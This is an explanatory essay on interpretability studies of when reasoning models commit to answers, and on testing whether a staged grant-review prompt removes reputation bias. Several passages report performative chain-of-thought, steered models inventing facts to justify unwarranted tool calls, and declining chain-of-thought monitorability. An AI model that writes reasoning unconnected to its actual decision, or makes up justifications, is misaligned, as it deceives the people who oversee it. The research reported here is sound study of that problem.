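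Steering changes the activations to see what they cause. The foundation could average the vectors from reviews that ended in "fund", subtract the average from those that ended in "decline", and add a multiple of the difference v to the model's vectors during a new review:

h′ = h + αv.

A positive α pushes towards funding and a negative one away from it. If the recommendation flips, the direction v has some influence on it.

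A successful probe is only limited evidence that the model has settled on an answer. If the model usually funds famous applicants, a probe that detects prizes in the prompt will predict its recommendations well, even if the model hasn't yet begun to weigh the prizes against anything else. Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, give the example of a model that always writes 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, although the task requires no planning. Probes can also pick up information that the model never uses.

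Forced answering shows which answer the model would give if it had to stop at a given point, but the model might have changed that answer if it had been free to continue.

### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana and colleagues compared three ways to predict a reasoning model's final answer partway through its chain of thought. They used attention probes, forced answering, and a second model, Gemini 2.5 Flash. Gemini read the text so far and had to either name the answer it indicated or reply that it didn't indicate one yet. When the probe predicts the answer well before Gemini does, the reasoning model is still writing as if the question were open. Boppana and colleagues call such text performative.

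The experiments tested DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B on MMLU, where most questions need only recall, and on the harder GPQA-Diamond. On MMLU, the probe and forced answering were already accurate at the start of the chain, and the reader reached similar accuracy later. On GPQA-Diamond, all the methods started out much less accurate and improved gradually. The table shows the average difference between how fast the probe's accuracy and the reader's accuracy rose along the chain.

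| Model | MMLU | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.435 | 0.227 |

A value near 0 means that each stretch of text helped the probe and the reader about equally. A probe that stayed 20 points ahead of the reader throughout would also score 0, so the 0.012 doesn't show that DeepSeek-R1's text revealed everything on hard questions. The contrast between easy and hard questions was much weaker in GPT-OSS.

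We should expect some delay in any text that gives reasons before a conclusion, so calling all of it performative goes too far. The stronger evidence of performative reasoning comes from 215 of 522 MMLU chains from DeepSeek-R1, in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% from the start and never dropped below that. One of the questions asked what "New World Order" meant. The model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe stayed above 90% for the same option.

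In other chains, the written reasoning and the probe's prediction changed together. On a question about the output of a line of Python, the probe at first predicted the answer that is correct in Python 2. At step 38 the reasoning turned to how Python 3 differs, and both the text and the probe's prediction changed to another answer.

Remarks in which the model reconsiders or backtracks were about twice as common in chains without steady high confidence, so they are some indication of its uncertainty. Their timing was less informative. On MMLU, DeepSeek-R1's remarks tended to follow a shift in the probe's output, whereas GPT-OSS's tended to come before one, and the pattern changed with the length of text the researchers compared. If the foundation's model writes "on reflection, the budget is a concern", that sentence doesn't reliably mark when its recommendation changed.

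Probes could decode the answer earlier in larger models. On MMLU, the probe for the full DeepSeek-R1, with 671 billion parameters, was accurate almost from the start of the chain. The probe for a version with 1.5 billion parameters started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the chain. So whether a question is easy in this sense depends on the model.

Boppana and colleagues also tested stopping DeepSeek-R1 early and using the probe's prediction as the answer. On MMLU, stopping when the probe's confidence reached 95% kept 97% of the original accuracy and saved 68% of the tokens. On GPQA, stopping at 80% confidence also kept 97% of the accuracy and saved half the tokens. So even on hard questions, the model often generated a good deal of text after the probe could predict its answer.

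### A jump partway through the chain

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. They cut each chain after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence pᵢ in the answer it gave after sentence i. The commitment boundary is the sentence with the largest rise in confidence:

i* = the value of i for which pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁ is greatest.

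Every chain has a largest rise in confidence, so this definition doesn't establish that models settle on an answer suddenly. The size of the rise is better evidence. In 3,119 chains that GPT-OSS-20B wrote for mathematics problems, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. Confidence was mostly close to either its level without reasoning or its level after the full chain.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that the position of the boundary depends more on the model family than on the difficulty of the task. Across four sets of mathematics, logic and science problems, Gemma 4 26B reached it after 13% to 23% of the chain, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%. Scalena and colleagues dropped every chain where the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which helps reconcile their conclusion with the MMLU results. This removed the easiest questions and most of the cases in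 which a model might have settled on an answer before writing anything.

The text before the boundary clearly helped settle the answer. In many chains, the model reached fair confidence in one or more other answers before switching to its final one, and these chains were more than twice as long as those that went straight to the final answer. After the boundary, the text often included hedging and rechecking, but the forced answer rarely changed.

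To test this, the researchers changed numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's solutions to AIME problems:

| Share of numbers changed | Same answer, changes before the boundary | Same answer, changes after it |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The comparison is somewhat biased toward their conclusion. When they changed the later text, they left the earlier part intact, and it was already enough to determine the answer, but when they changed the earlier part, they also removed everything after it. The later text also had some effect, since heavy changes to it altered 28% of the answers.

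Scalena and colleagues then trained probes to detect the boundary while the model was writing, which shortened chains by up to 55%. They describe the loss of accuracy as negligible, but it varied. On one set of mathematics problems, a cautious setting kept 98% of the accuracy and used 26% fewer tokens. On logic puzzles, accuracy fell from 97% to 86%, while token use fell by only 6%. They acknowledge that the forcing phrase pushes the model to commit to an answer, and that the later text may serve purposes that forcing an answer can't measure, such as preparing for follow-up questions.

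Zhang and colleagues measured at shorter intervals, on a simpler task. They asked Qwen3-4B whether the sum of four numbers was even and had it write five lines ending in a verdict. At every token they computed δ, the log-odds of continuing with "yes" rather than "no". They counted the answer as settled once δ favoured the eventual verdict by at least 2 (88% confidence) and kept the same sign from then on. This happened on average 17 tokens before the verdict, or roughly 26 tokens into the response. When the question was whether one sum was larger than another, the answer settled about 31 tokens before the verdict, almost as soon as the model began to write. This may be because rough sizes are often enough to compare two sums, while evenness depends on every number.

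The early preference was not always right. The model got 16% of the comparisons wrong, and its preference just before the verdict matched its answer every time, even when the answer was wrong. Steering the activations moved δ but did not reliably change the written verdict, so measuring a preference accurately may not reveal what controls the answer.

### Choices readable before the first word

The boundary study left out questions that the models could answer at once. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) studied a quick decision of this kind, whether a model calls an external tool, such as a weather service, or replies without one. Using two sets of test requests, they trained simple probes on the internal states of Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B from just before the first token of reasoning.

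They scored the probes by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random case with a tool call above a random case without one. Guessing gives 0.5. The probes scored above 0.95 in three of the four combinations of model and test set, and above 0.90 in the fourth. The probes became less accurate about 5% of the way into the reasoning and were nearly perfect by the end. The first reading agreed with the last in more than 80% of cases. The dip may mean that the choice briefly became unsettled during the reasoning, or just that the vectors at that point mostly encoded something else.

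These probes have the same problem as a probe that detects prizes. The prompt lists the available tools, so a probe can predict the model's choice by detecting whether any of them suits the request. In one test set, many cases without a tool call came from a collection built around unsuitable tools.

Steering provides better evidence. According to the paper's summary, it flipped between 7% and 79% of choices, depending on the model and test set. With the strongest push and with reasoning switched on, the rates were:

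| Model and test set | Call → no call | No call → call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

Adding a vector of similar size from an unrelated task flipped no choices, so the vector's direction mattered, not just the size of the disturbance. However, Esakkiraja and colleagues computed the vector that did flip choices from activations before the reasoning, then added it throughout the prompt and the response. The experiment therefore shows that this direction influences the choice, but not that the model's state before the first word had already fixed it.

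After a flip, the model's text often defended the new decision. One user asked the model to play a song when the only tool set the volume. Without steering, Qwen explained that it couldn't play music, but with steering it reasoned that it should set the volume to 100 and presented this as the correct action. Two other language models classified the responses. They agreed on how Qwen had come to make an unwarranted tool call in 58 cases from the first test set, and in 53 of these Qwen had invented facts or intentions to support the call. Prizes could affect the foundation's written comments in a similar way, though a steering vector is a much cruder intervention than a paragraph in the prompt.

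Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, found a related failure without any steering. The question was whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. Driving is right, because the car has to be there. Qwen3-8B recommended walking in 194 of 210 runs and driving in 10, and reasoning at length barely helped. Requiring a fixed answer structure with an "Action" section didn't help. All 40 randomly sampled runs with that structure recommended walking, compared with 34 of 40 without any system prompt. Jo suggests that an early slot for the action fixes the answer too soon. That would matter to anyone designing a staged prompt, but the difference is small and comes from a single question.

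Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations. Just before the recommendation appeared, the oracle answered "walk" in 15 of 22 runs (68%), compared with 17% of readings on unrelated prompts. It also answered "walk" in five of the six runs that ended correctly, which suggests the reasoning may have overturned a default late on. The samples are small, and the oracle was very sensitive to wording. When its input included the recommendation, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 runs if the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 if the question was open. So when the oracle finds no early answer, it may have missed one.

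Jo also summarises a larger 2026 study in which Cox and colleagues decoded final answers before the chain of thought began, with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks. Steering along the decoded direction flipped more than half of the answers.

### How far ahead the activations reach

Probes detect much less on tasks that need step-by-step work. In *How Far Ahead Do LLMs Plan?*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict, from each point in the chain, the final answer, the next few tokens and the length of the reasoning. They used 12 tasks and two models, Qwen3-32B and a 7-billion-parameter model that they had trained on those tasks.

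In one task, the model had to say whether a digit appeared an even or odd number of times in a list, and it worked through the list one digit at a time. For the specially trained model, the probe gave the correct final answer these probabilities after each of the last four digits:

| Fourth from last | Third from last | Second from last | Last |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49% | 51% | 51% | 97% |

A probe predicted the answer no better than chance until the model had completed the count. A weak probe could produce the same pattern, but the models also scored near chance when they had to answer this question without writing anything first, so there was probably no early answer to find. On a task about whether two points in a network were connected, a probe likewise could not predict the answer until the model had written out a full path or loop.

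Xu and colleagues did find rough early signs of the answer on MMLU and common-sense questions. On almost all tasks, the probe's best early reading was less accurate than the answer the model gave when told to respond immediately. They interpret the early signal as a general impression rather than reasoning completed in advance, although some of the errors may come from the probe rather than the model.

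The signal was still good enough to identify questions that didn't need reasoning. Qwen3-32B skipped its chain of thought whenever the early reading was very confident, which happened on 16.2% of the common-sense questions, 12.4% of MMLU, 1.2% of GPQA and none of the digit-counting problems. Its average accuracy fell by only 0.03 points.

The probes could not predict the wording of the chain far ahead. In the specially trained model, the correct token was among the probe's five best guesses more than half the time for the next two tokens, which may be no more than two words. Accuracy then declined, except in repetitive text such as the digit counts. This suggests that the model has not worked out much of a sentence in advance, but a vector could still contain a leaning towards "fund" without containing any of the sentences justifying it.

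In *Internal Planning in Language Models*, Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025) compressed groups of activations into short codes instead of training a probe for each answer. They then measured how much the codes from before the output had in common with those from later text. The link extended further ahead when the task required looking ahead. The activations also contained information about correct continuations that the model didn't use. So even if an investigator finds "fund" in the foundation's model at the end of the prompt, "decline" may be there too.

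### When a planned word shapes the text before it

An early recommendation harms step one only if it changes what the model writes there. Hanna and Ameisen include this kind of effect in their definition of latent planning, which has two conditions. In forward planning, an internal representation of a later word causes the model to write that word. In backward planning, the same representation also causes the model to write earlier text that leads up to the word. In the foundation's case, backward planning would mean that a representation of "fund" raised the methods score.

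In the smallest possible test case, the earlier text is one word. The sentence "Someone who handles financial records is" needs to continue with "an" if the word after it is going to be "accountant". Among Qwen3 models of 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, the smallest always chose "a", while the largest chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it.

To look for the cause, Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders, which break the activity of a model's feed-forward layers into many features, most of them inactive at any moment. Features for "accountant" were active before the model had written the article. Switching such features off made a correct "an" less likely. In cases where the model had failed, making them five times as strong made "an" more likely, but amplifying random features did not. This is causal evidence that a word the model hasn't written yet can influence the one before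 it.

The evidence was weaker over longer stretches of text. The researchers gave the models 985 opening lines and asked for a second line that rhymed. The larger models succeeded more than half the time and had often identified a rhyme in advance, but that rhyme seldom influenced the rest of the line. Earlier work by Lindsey and colleagues did find such influence in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where a representation of "rabbit" affected the whole line that ended in that word. In the Qwen models, both kinds of planning improved with size, and identifying the rhyme in advance (forward planning) developed faster than shaping the line around it.

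Frontier models in 2026 are much more capable than any of these, so they may well plan backward over longer passages. But three scored paragraphs are still a large step up from one line of verse, and these experiments don't test whether models plan backward at that length.

### Several computations at once

Asking when the answer is settled assumes that a single process produces it. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) reviews evidence that several processes often run in parallel. In a 2024 study by Dutta and colleagues, a model writing out its steps was also computing an answer directly from the question, and the two computations came together in the later layers. Nikankin and colleagues found in 2025 that models do arithmetic with many simple rules of thumb instead of one step-by-step procedure.

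The same survey covers good evidence that models work in order. Some attention heads retrieve the result of the previous written step for use in the next one, and some neurons track the current state of a problem. Pan and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought combines step-by-step work with shortcuts and occasional justification after the fact.

This would explain much of the apparent conflict between the probing studies. On a recall question, the model can reach an answer immediately by the direct route and still go on to write out its reasoning. The direct route fails on the digit-counting task, so the model can reach the answer only through the text it writes.

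In the foundation's review, the model could reach its answer both directly, from the prizes to "fund", and through the written steps. A probe might then detect only the direct route, while editing a score would reveal only the route through the steps. Neither result would show how much each route contributed.

### What an early answer means for stage one

A current model can probably judge a grant proposal without written steps, so it will probably lean towards "fund" or "decline" by the end of the prompt. In a staged prompt, the prizes help produce that leaning before the model writes step one. The effect is probably strongest when the decision seems obvious, as when a celebrated laboratory submits a competent proposal.

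None of these studies examined a staged review, and an early leaning wouldn't necessarily make one unreliable. The model may have leaned towards funding because of the proposal's text alone, or it may keep the methods score largely separate from the recommendation. A probe that predicts the recommendation can't distinguish these cases from one in which the prizes changed the score.

A long budget check offers some protection, because the model can't have the result until it has worked through the check. The model could still be biased towards the applicant and treat any discrepancy it finds leniently.

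The set of questions that models can settle without writing is also growing. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to oversee are weakening. The technical report behind it, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), adds that some of them are weakening faster than the institute had anticipated. One change is that models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without written steps, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about 6 minutes.

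OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) reports that models reason better without a written chain when their initial training makes them better at predicting text, and that some changes in architecture have the same effect. As models improve in these ordinary ways, a budget check that one model has to write out may be something its successor can do before it starts writing step one. If the foundation finds that its staged prompt works with one model, it can't assume the prompt will work with the next.

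## Running a test on a staged prompt

The foundation can measure how much an applicant's reputation affects the text-only score by changing only the reputation paragraph. This test needs only prompts and scores, so it also works on a model whose reasoning the foundation can't see.

### Swapping the reputation

For each proposal in a sample, the foundation writes two reputation paragraphs, one for a famous applicant and one for an unknown applicant. It sends the staged prompt once with each and compares the two step-one scores. If they differ, either the reputation affected the score or the model's answers vary from call to call.

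The two paragraphs should differ as little as possible except in prestige. Howell and colleagues paired Harvard with Bridgewater State University, about 30 miles away, and Stanford with a public university in the same state, keeping geography roughly constant. They also sent each evaluation as a separate request so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. Recent proposals are safer than old ones because the model is less likely to recognise the real applicant. For a similar reason, *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) used conference papers submitted after its models' training data ended.

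The foundation then needs two comparisons. The first repeats the swap with an unstaged prompt, which contains the same material and asks for a text-only score and a recommendation, but sets no order. If this prompt dropped the words "on its text alone", the comparison would mix the effect of removing that phrase with the effect of removing the stages.

The other comparison measures noise. The foundation removes the reputation paragraph and sends each prompt twice, so reputation can't explain any difference between the two scores.

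### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. The foundation tests 200 proposals and counts a score as changed if it moves by at least one point.

| Prompt | What differs between the two calls | Scores that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Unstaged | Reputation paragraph | 48 of 200 (24%) |
| Staged | Reputation paragraph | 36 of 200 (18%) |
| Either, without the reputation paragraph | Nothing | 4 of 200 (2%) |

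The staged prompt seems to help, but most of the influence is still there. After subtracting the noise, the share that remains is

(18 − 2) / (24 − 2) = 16 / 22 ≈ 73%.

A different sample of 200 proposals would give somewhat different figures. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives the standard error of a proportion p measured on n items as √(p(1 − p) / n). For the 18%, this is √(0.18 × 0.82 / 200), or about 2.7 percentage points, and for the 24% it is about 3.0.

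If the two prompts had scored different proposals, the standard error of the 6-point difference would be √(2.7² + 3.0²), or about 4 points. The 95% interval would run from −2 to 14 points, which would not rule out the possibility that the stages had no effect.

But both prompts scored the same proposals, and a proposal whose score changes easily under one prompt will often change under the other. Suppose that 30 scores changed under both prompts, 18 only under the unstaged one and 6 only under the staged one. The 30 shared changes cancel out, and the standard error of the difference is

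√(18 + 6 − (18 − 6)² / 200) / 200 ≈ 2.4 percentage points.

The interval now runs from about 1 to 11 points, which is reasonable evidence that the stages helped a little. The estimate that 73% of the influence remains is imprecise, with an approximate 95% interval from 54% to 92%.

Pairing requires no extra model calls, and averaging several calls per item helps further. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates that the two together reduce the smallest detectable difference between typical models on a 164-question test from 11 points to between 2 and 4. In this example, the foundation would need about 250 proposals for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 6 points, according to Miller's sample-size formula.

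### Noise and neutral edits

The calculation above assumed the same noise rate for both prompts, which may be wrong. In *Behind Aggregate Scores*, Yorke (2026) had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 questions under eight sets of instructions, and repeated each set unchanged. When GPT-4.1 reasoned before its verdict, 17.7% to 21.2% of the outcomes changed on a repeat, compared with 2.0% to 7.0% when it gave only the verdict.

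A staged prompt makes the model write more before it finishes, so its results may well be noisier. The foundation should measure each prompt's noise separately and subtract it from that prompt's result.

Variation between repeated calls may also be too low a baseline, because models react to changes in wording that shouldn't matter. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer on 14.9% of them. When they only paraphrased one sentence, it changed its answer on 14.1%. In a second experiment with two Llama models, 14 of 24 effects exceeded the variation between repeated calls, but 12 of those were indistinguishable from the effect of a paraphrase.

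The foundation should therefore add a neutral edit that rewords the reputation paragraph without changing the applicant's standing. This edit should change about as many words as the swap does. In Yang and colleagues' tests, 6% of answers to one question changed when 5% of the text was paraphrased, and 14% changed when 60% was. Rewording can shift the meaning slightly, which would make the test too strict.

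The choice of baseline can matter a great deal, as these invented figures for the same 18% and 24% show:

| Baseline | Changes, staged | Changes, unstaged | Influence remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeats, equally noisy prompts | 2% | 2% | 73% |
| Repeats, staged prompt noisier | 6% | 2% | 55% |
| Neutral rewording | 10% | 10% | 57% |

The direction of the changes also helps identify their cause. If 30 of the 36 changed scores were higher for the famous applicant, reputation is the likely cause. If the changes split evenly, the model may just be sensitive to any edit. In Yorke's study, 56 outcomes moved towards one model and 49 towards the other between two identical runs, so the average barely changed even though about a fifth of the verdicts did.

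Whole-number scores can hide a small influence. For accepted papers in *Justice in Judgment*, Ministral 8B gave the versions with strong and weak affiliations the same whole-number rating 94.2% of the time. The researchers then computed an average rating to two decimals from the model's probabilities for each possible rating. By that measure, the strong affiliation won 68.6% of comparisons and the weak one won 26.6%. This shows a consistent direction but doesn't show that the effect is large, because a difference of 0.01 counts as a win.

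A foundation without access to these probabilities can average several scores per proposal instead. Small shifts matter if it ranks proposals by score. In *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models*, Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) had open-weight models score 2,267 British research proposals from 1 to 6. Gemma 3 27B's scores, averaged over ten differently worded prompts, had a standard deviation of about 0.3, against more than 0.8 for the human reviewers. When scores are that close together, a prize that adds 0.3 points can move a proposal past many others.

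### Reversing the stages and the texts

The staged prompt might reduce the influence of reputation because it sets an order, or only because it makes the model write more about the proposal. To find out which, the foundation can reverse the stages, so the model discusses the reputation first and then scores the proposal. It can also reverse the order in which the two texts appear in the prompt. Combining these changes gives four arrangements, and the foundation runs the swap in each.

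The test should compare how much the swap changes the scores in each arrangement, not the scores themselves. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?*, Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues (2026) told six open-weight models to score stories or summaries on several criteria in a stated order. Changing that order significantly affected the scores in 58 of 60 combinations of model and criterion, by up to 0.80 points on a 5-point scale. A text score could therefore rise or fall when it moves to second place, even if reputation has no effect on it.

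Suppose the swap changes these shares of the text scores (again invented):

| Order of texts in the prompt | Text scored first | Reputation discussed first |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal, then reputation | 18% | 27% |
| Reputation, then proposal | 21% | 30% |

Reversing the stages adds 9 points and reversing the texts adds 3. The requested order clearly matters here. The foundation's original arrangement is the best of the four, but the text score is still far more sensitive to reputation than the 2% noise rate can explain.

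Other patterns would call for different conclusions:

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| The swap has the same effect with and without stages | The stages don't reduce the influence of reputation |
| The stages reduce the effect equally in either order | Something else in the staged prompt helps, such as more writing about the criteria |
| Only the order of the texts matters | The layout affects the result, and the stages do not |
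| The swap has no effect beyond the baseline in any prompt | Reputation has little influence on these proposals, or the sample is too small to detect it |

In the last case, the foundation can't credit the stages with the good result, because there was no influence for them to remove.

### Two published comparisons

*Epistemic Blinding* (Cuccarese, 2026) describes a protocol for checking whether a model's answer comes from the supplied data or from what the model learned in training about the names in that data. The analyst replaces every occurrence of a name with the same code, such as "Gene_088", removes or disguises other clues to identity, and shuffles the rows. The analyst then gives the model the coded and original versions in separate new sessions, compares the two answers, and translates the codes back.

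Cuccarese gave Claude data on 100 genes for each of four cancers and asked for the 20 best drug targets. On average, 16% of the list changed when codes replaced the gene names, although both versions included the same number of targets with approved drugs. For colorectal cancer, Claude ranked the well-known gene KRAS first when it saw the name and fifth when it saw only the code. With the name visible, it cited "proven therapeutic tractability via covalent RAS inhibitors", which was not in the data. In a second test, on shares in the S&P 500, an average of about 7 of the top 20 changed over five runs.

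The explanation for KRAS is good evidence that the model used outside knowledge. The 16% is harder to interpret because some of the lists might have changed anyway. Cuccarese ran each version once per cancer and didn't compare two identical runs. The five runs on shares show how much the overlap varies, but they don't provide this baseline either.

Hiding names can also remove useful information. In *Identity or Evidence?* (2026), replacing the names of genes and diseases with codes lowered accuracy on 286 clinical decisions from 78.3% to 53.1%, about what a model would get by always giving the most common answer. A gene's name identifies what the numbers refer to, so the drop in accuracy doesn't measure bias alone. The foundation's test has less of this problem because it keeps the proposal intact and replaces the reputation paragraph with another of similar length.

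In *Tampered ML*, models judged research by comparing 1,858 original experiment designs with flawed copies, seeing each pair in both orders. Across both orders, Claude Opus 4.6 was right in about 66% of comparisons. It was right in both orders for only 43% of pairs, compared with 25% for guessing. For 871 pairs, it was right in one order and wrong in the other. The newer Claude Opus 5 was right in both orders for 77.9% of pairs.

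The models mostly judged each pair once per order, so some of those 871 reversals are probably noise. But when a model was right in only one order, it was usually the order with the original design first, and noise wouldn't produce that pattern.

Scoring each design separately removes the order effect and is closer to what the foundation does, but it is a harder task for the model. All the models tested this way did worse, by 4 to 19 points, even with three scores per design. Opus 5 gave the original design the higher score 68.8% of the time, counting ties as half.

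### Results that are easy to misread

Reputation may still have influenced a step-one paragraph that discusses only methods and budget. Models in *Tampered ML* gave sound explanations for choices that they reversed when the order changed. The paragraph is more useful for showing that the staging failed. In *Justice in Judgment*, for example, Gemini sometimes listed an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a minor concern, which shows that it had considered the affiliation.

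If the foundation runs each proposal only once and a score goes from 7 to 8 after a swap, it can't tell whether the prizes caused the change. Setting the temperature to zero reduces the randomness but doesn't remove it. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), this lowered the share of GPT-4.1-mini's verdicts that changed on a repeat from 13.9% to 7.9%. Scores for long, open-ended texts may vary even more. *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026) reports that none of 60 essay scripts got the same total in all six runs at temperature zero, and some varied by up to 15 marks out of 100. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because it changes the model's behaviour and can bias the scores. Averaging several calls at the normal setting is safer.

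A test that includes only easy proposals can miss the influence of reputation. Suppose that half of the 200 proposals are clearly excellent or clearly poor, and the swap changes 2% of their scores. The other half are borderline, and the swap changes 34% of theirs. The overall rate is 18%, but a foundation that tested only the clear cases would find 2% and conclude that its staged prompt had removed nearly all the influence of reputation.

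Changes in real judgments are also concentrated in close cases. When Yorke repeated the standard instructions, 43.4% of tied comparisons changed, but only about 5% of those with a clear winner did. The foundation should therefore include plenty of proposals near its funding threshold and report their results separately. It should use a separate run to identify borderline proposals, as Yorke did, because a score that lands near the threshold by chance will tend to move away from it on the next call.

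Even a staged prompt that passes all these tests may give poor scores. In Thelwall and colleagues' study, the best model's scores had a rank correlation of only 0.26 with the reviewers' average, although the models saw only part of each application. The swap can show that a score doesn't depend on the applicant's reputation, but the foundation needs expert reviews to check whether the score reflects the proposal's quality.
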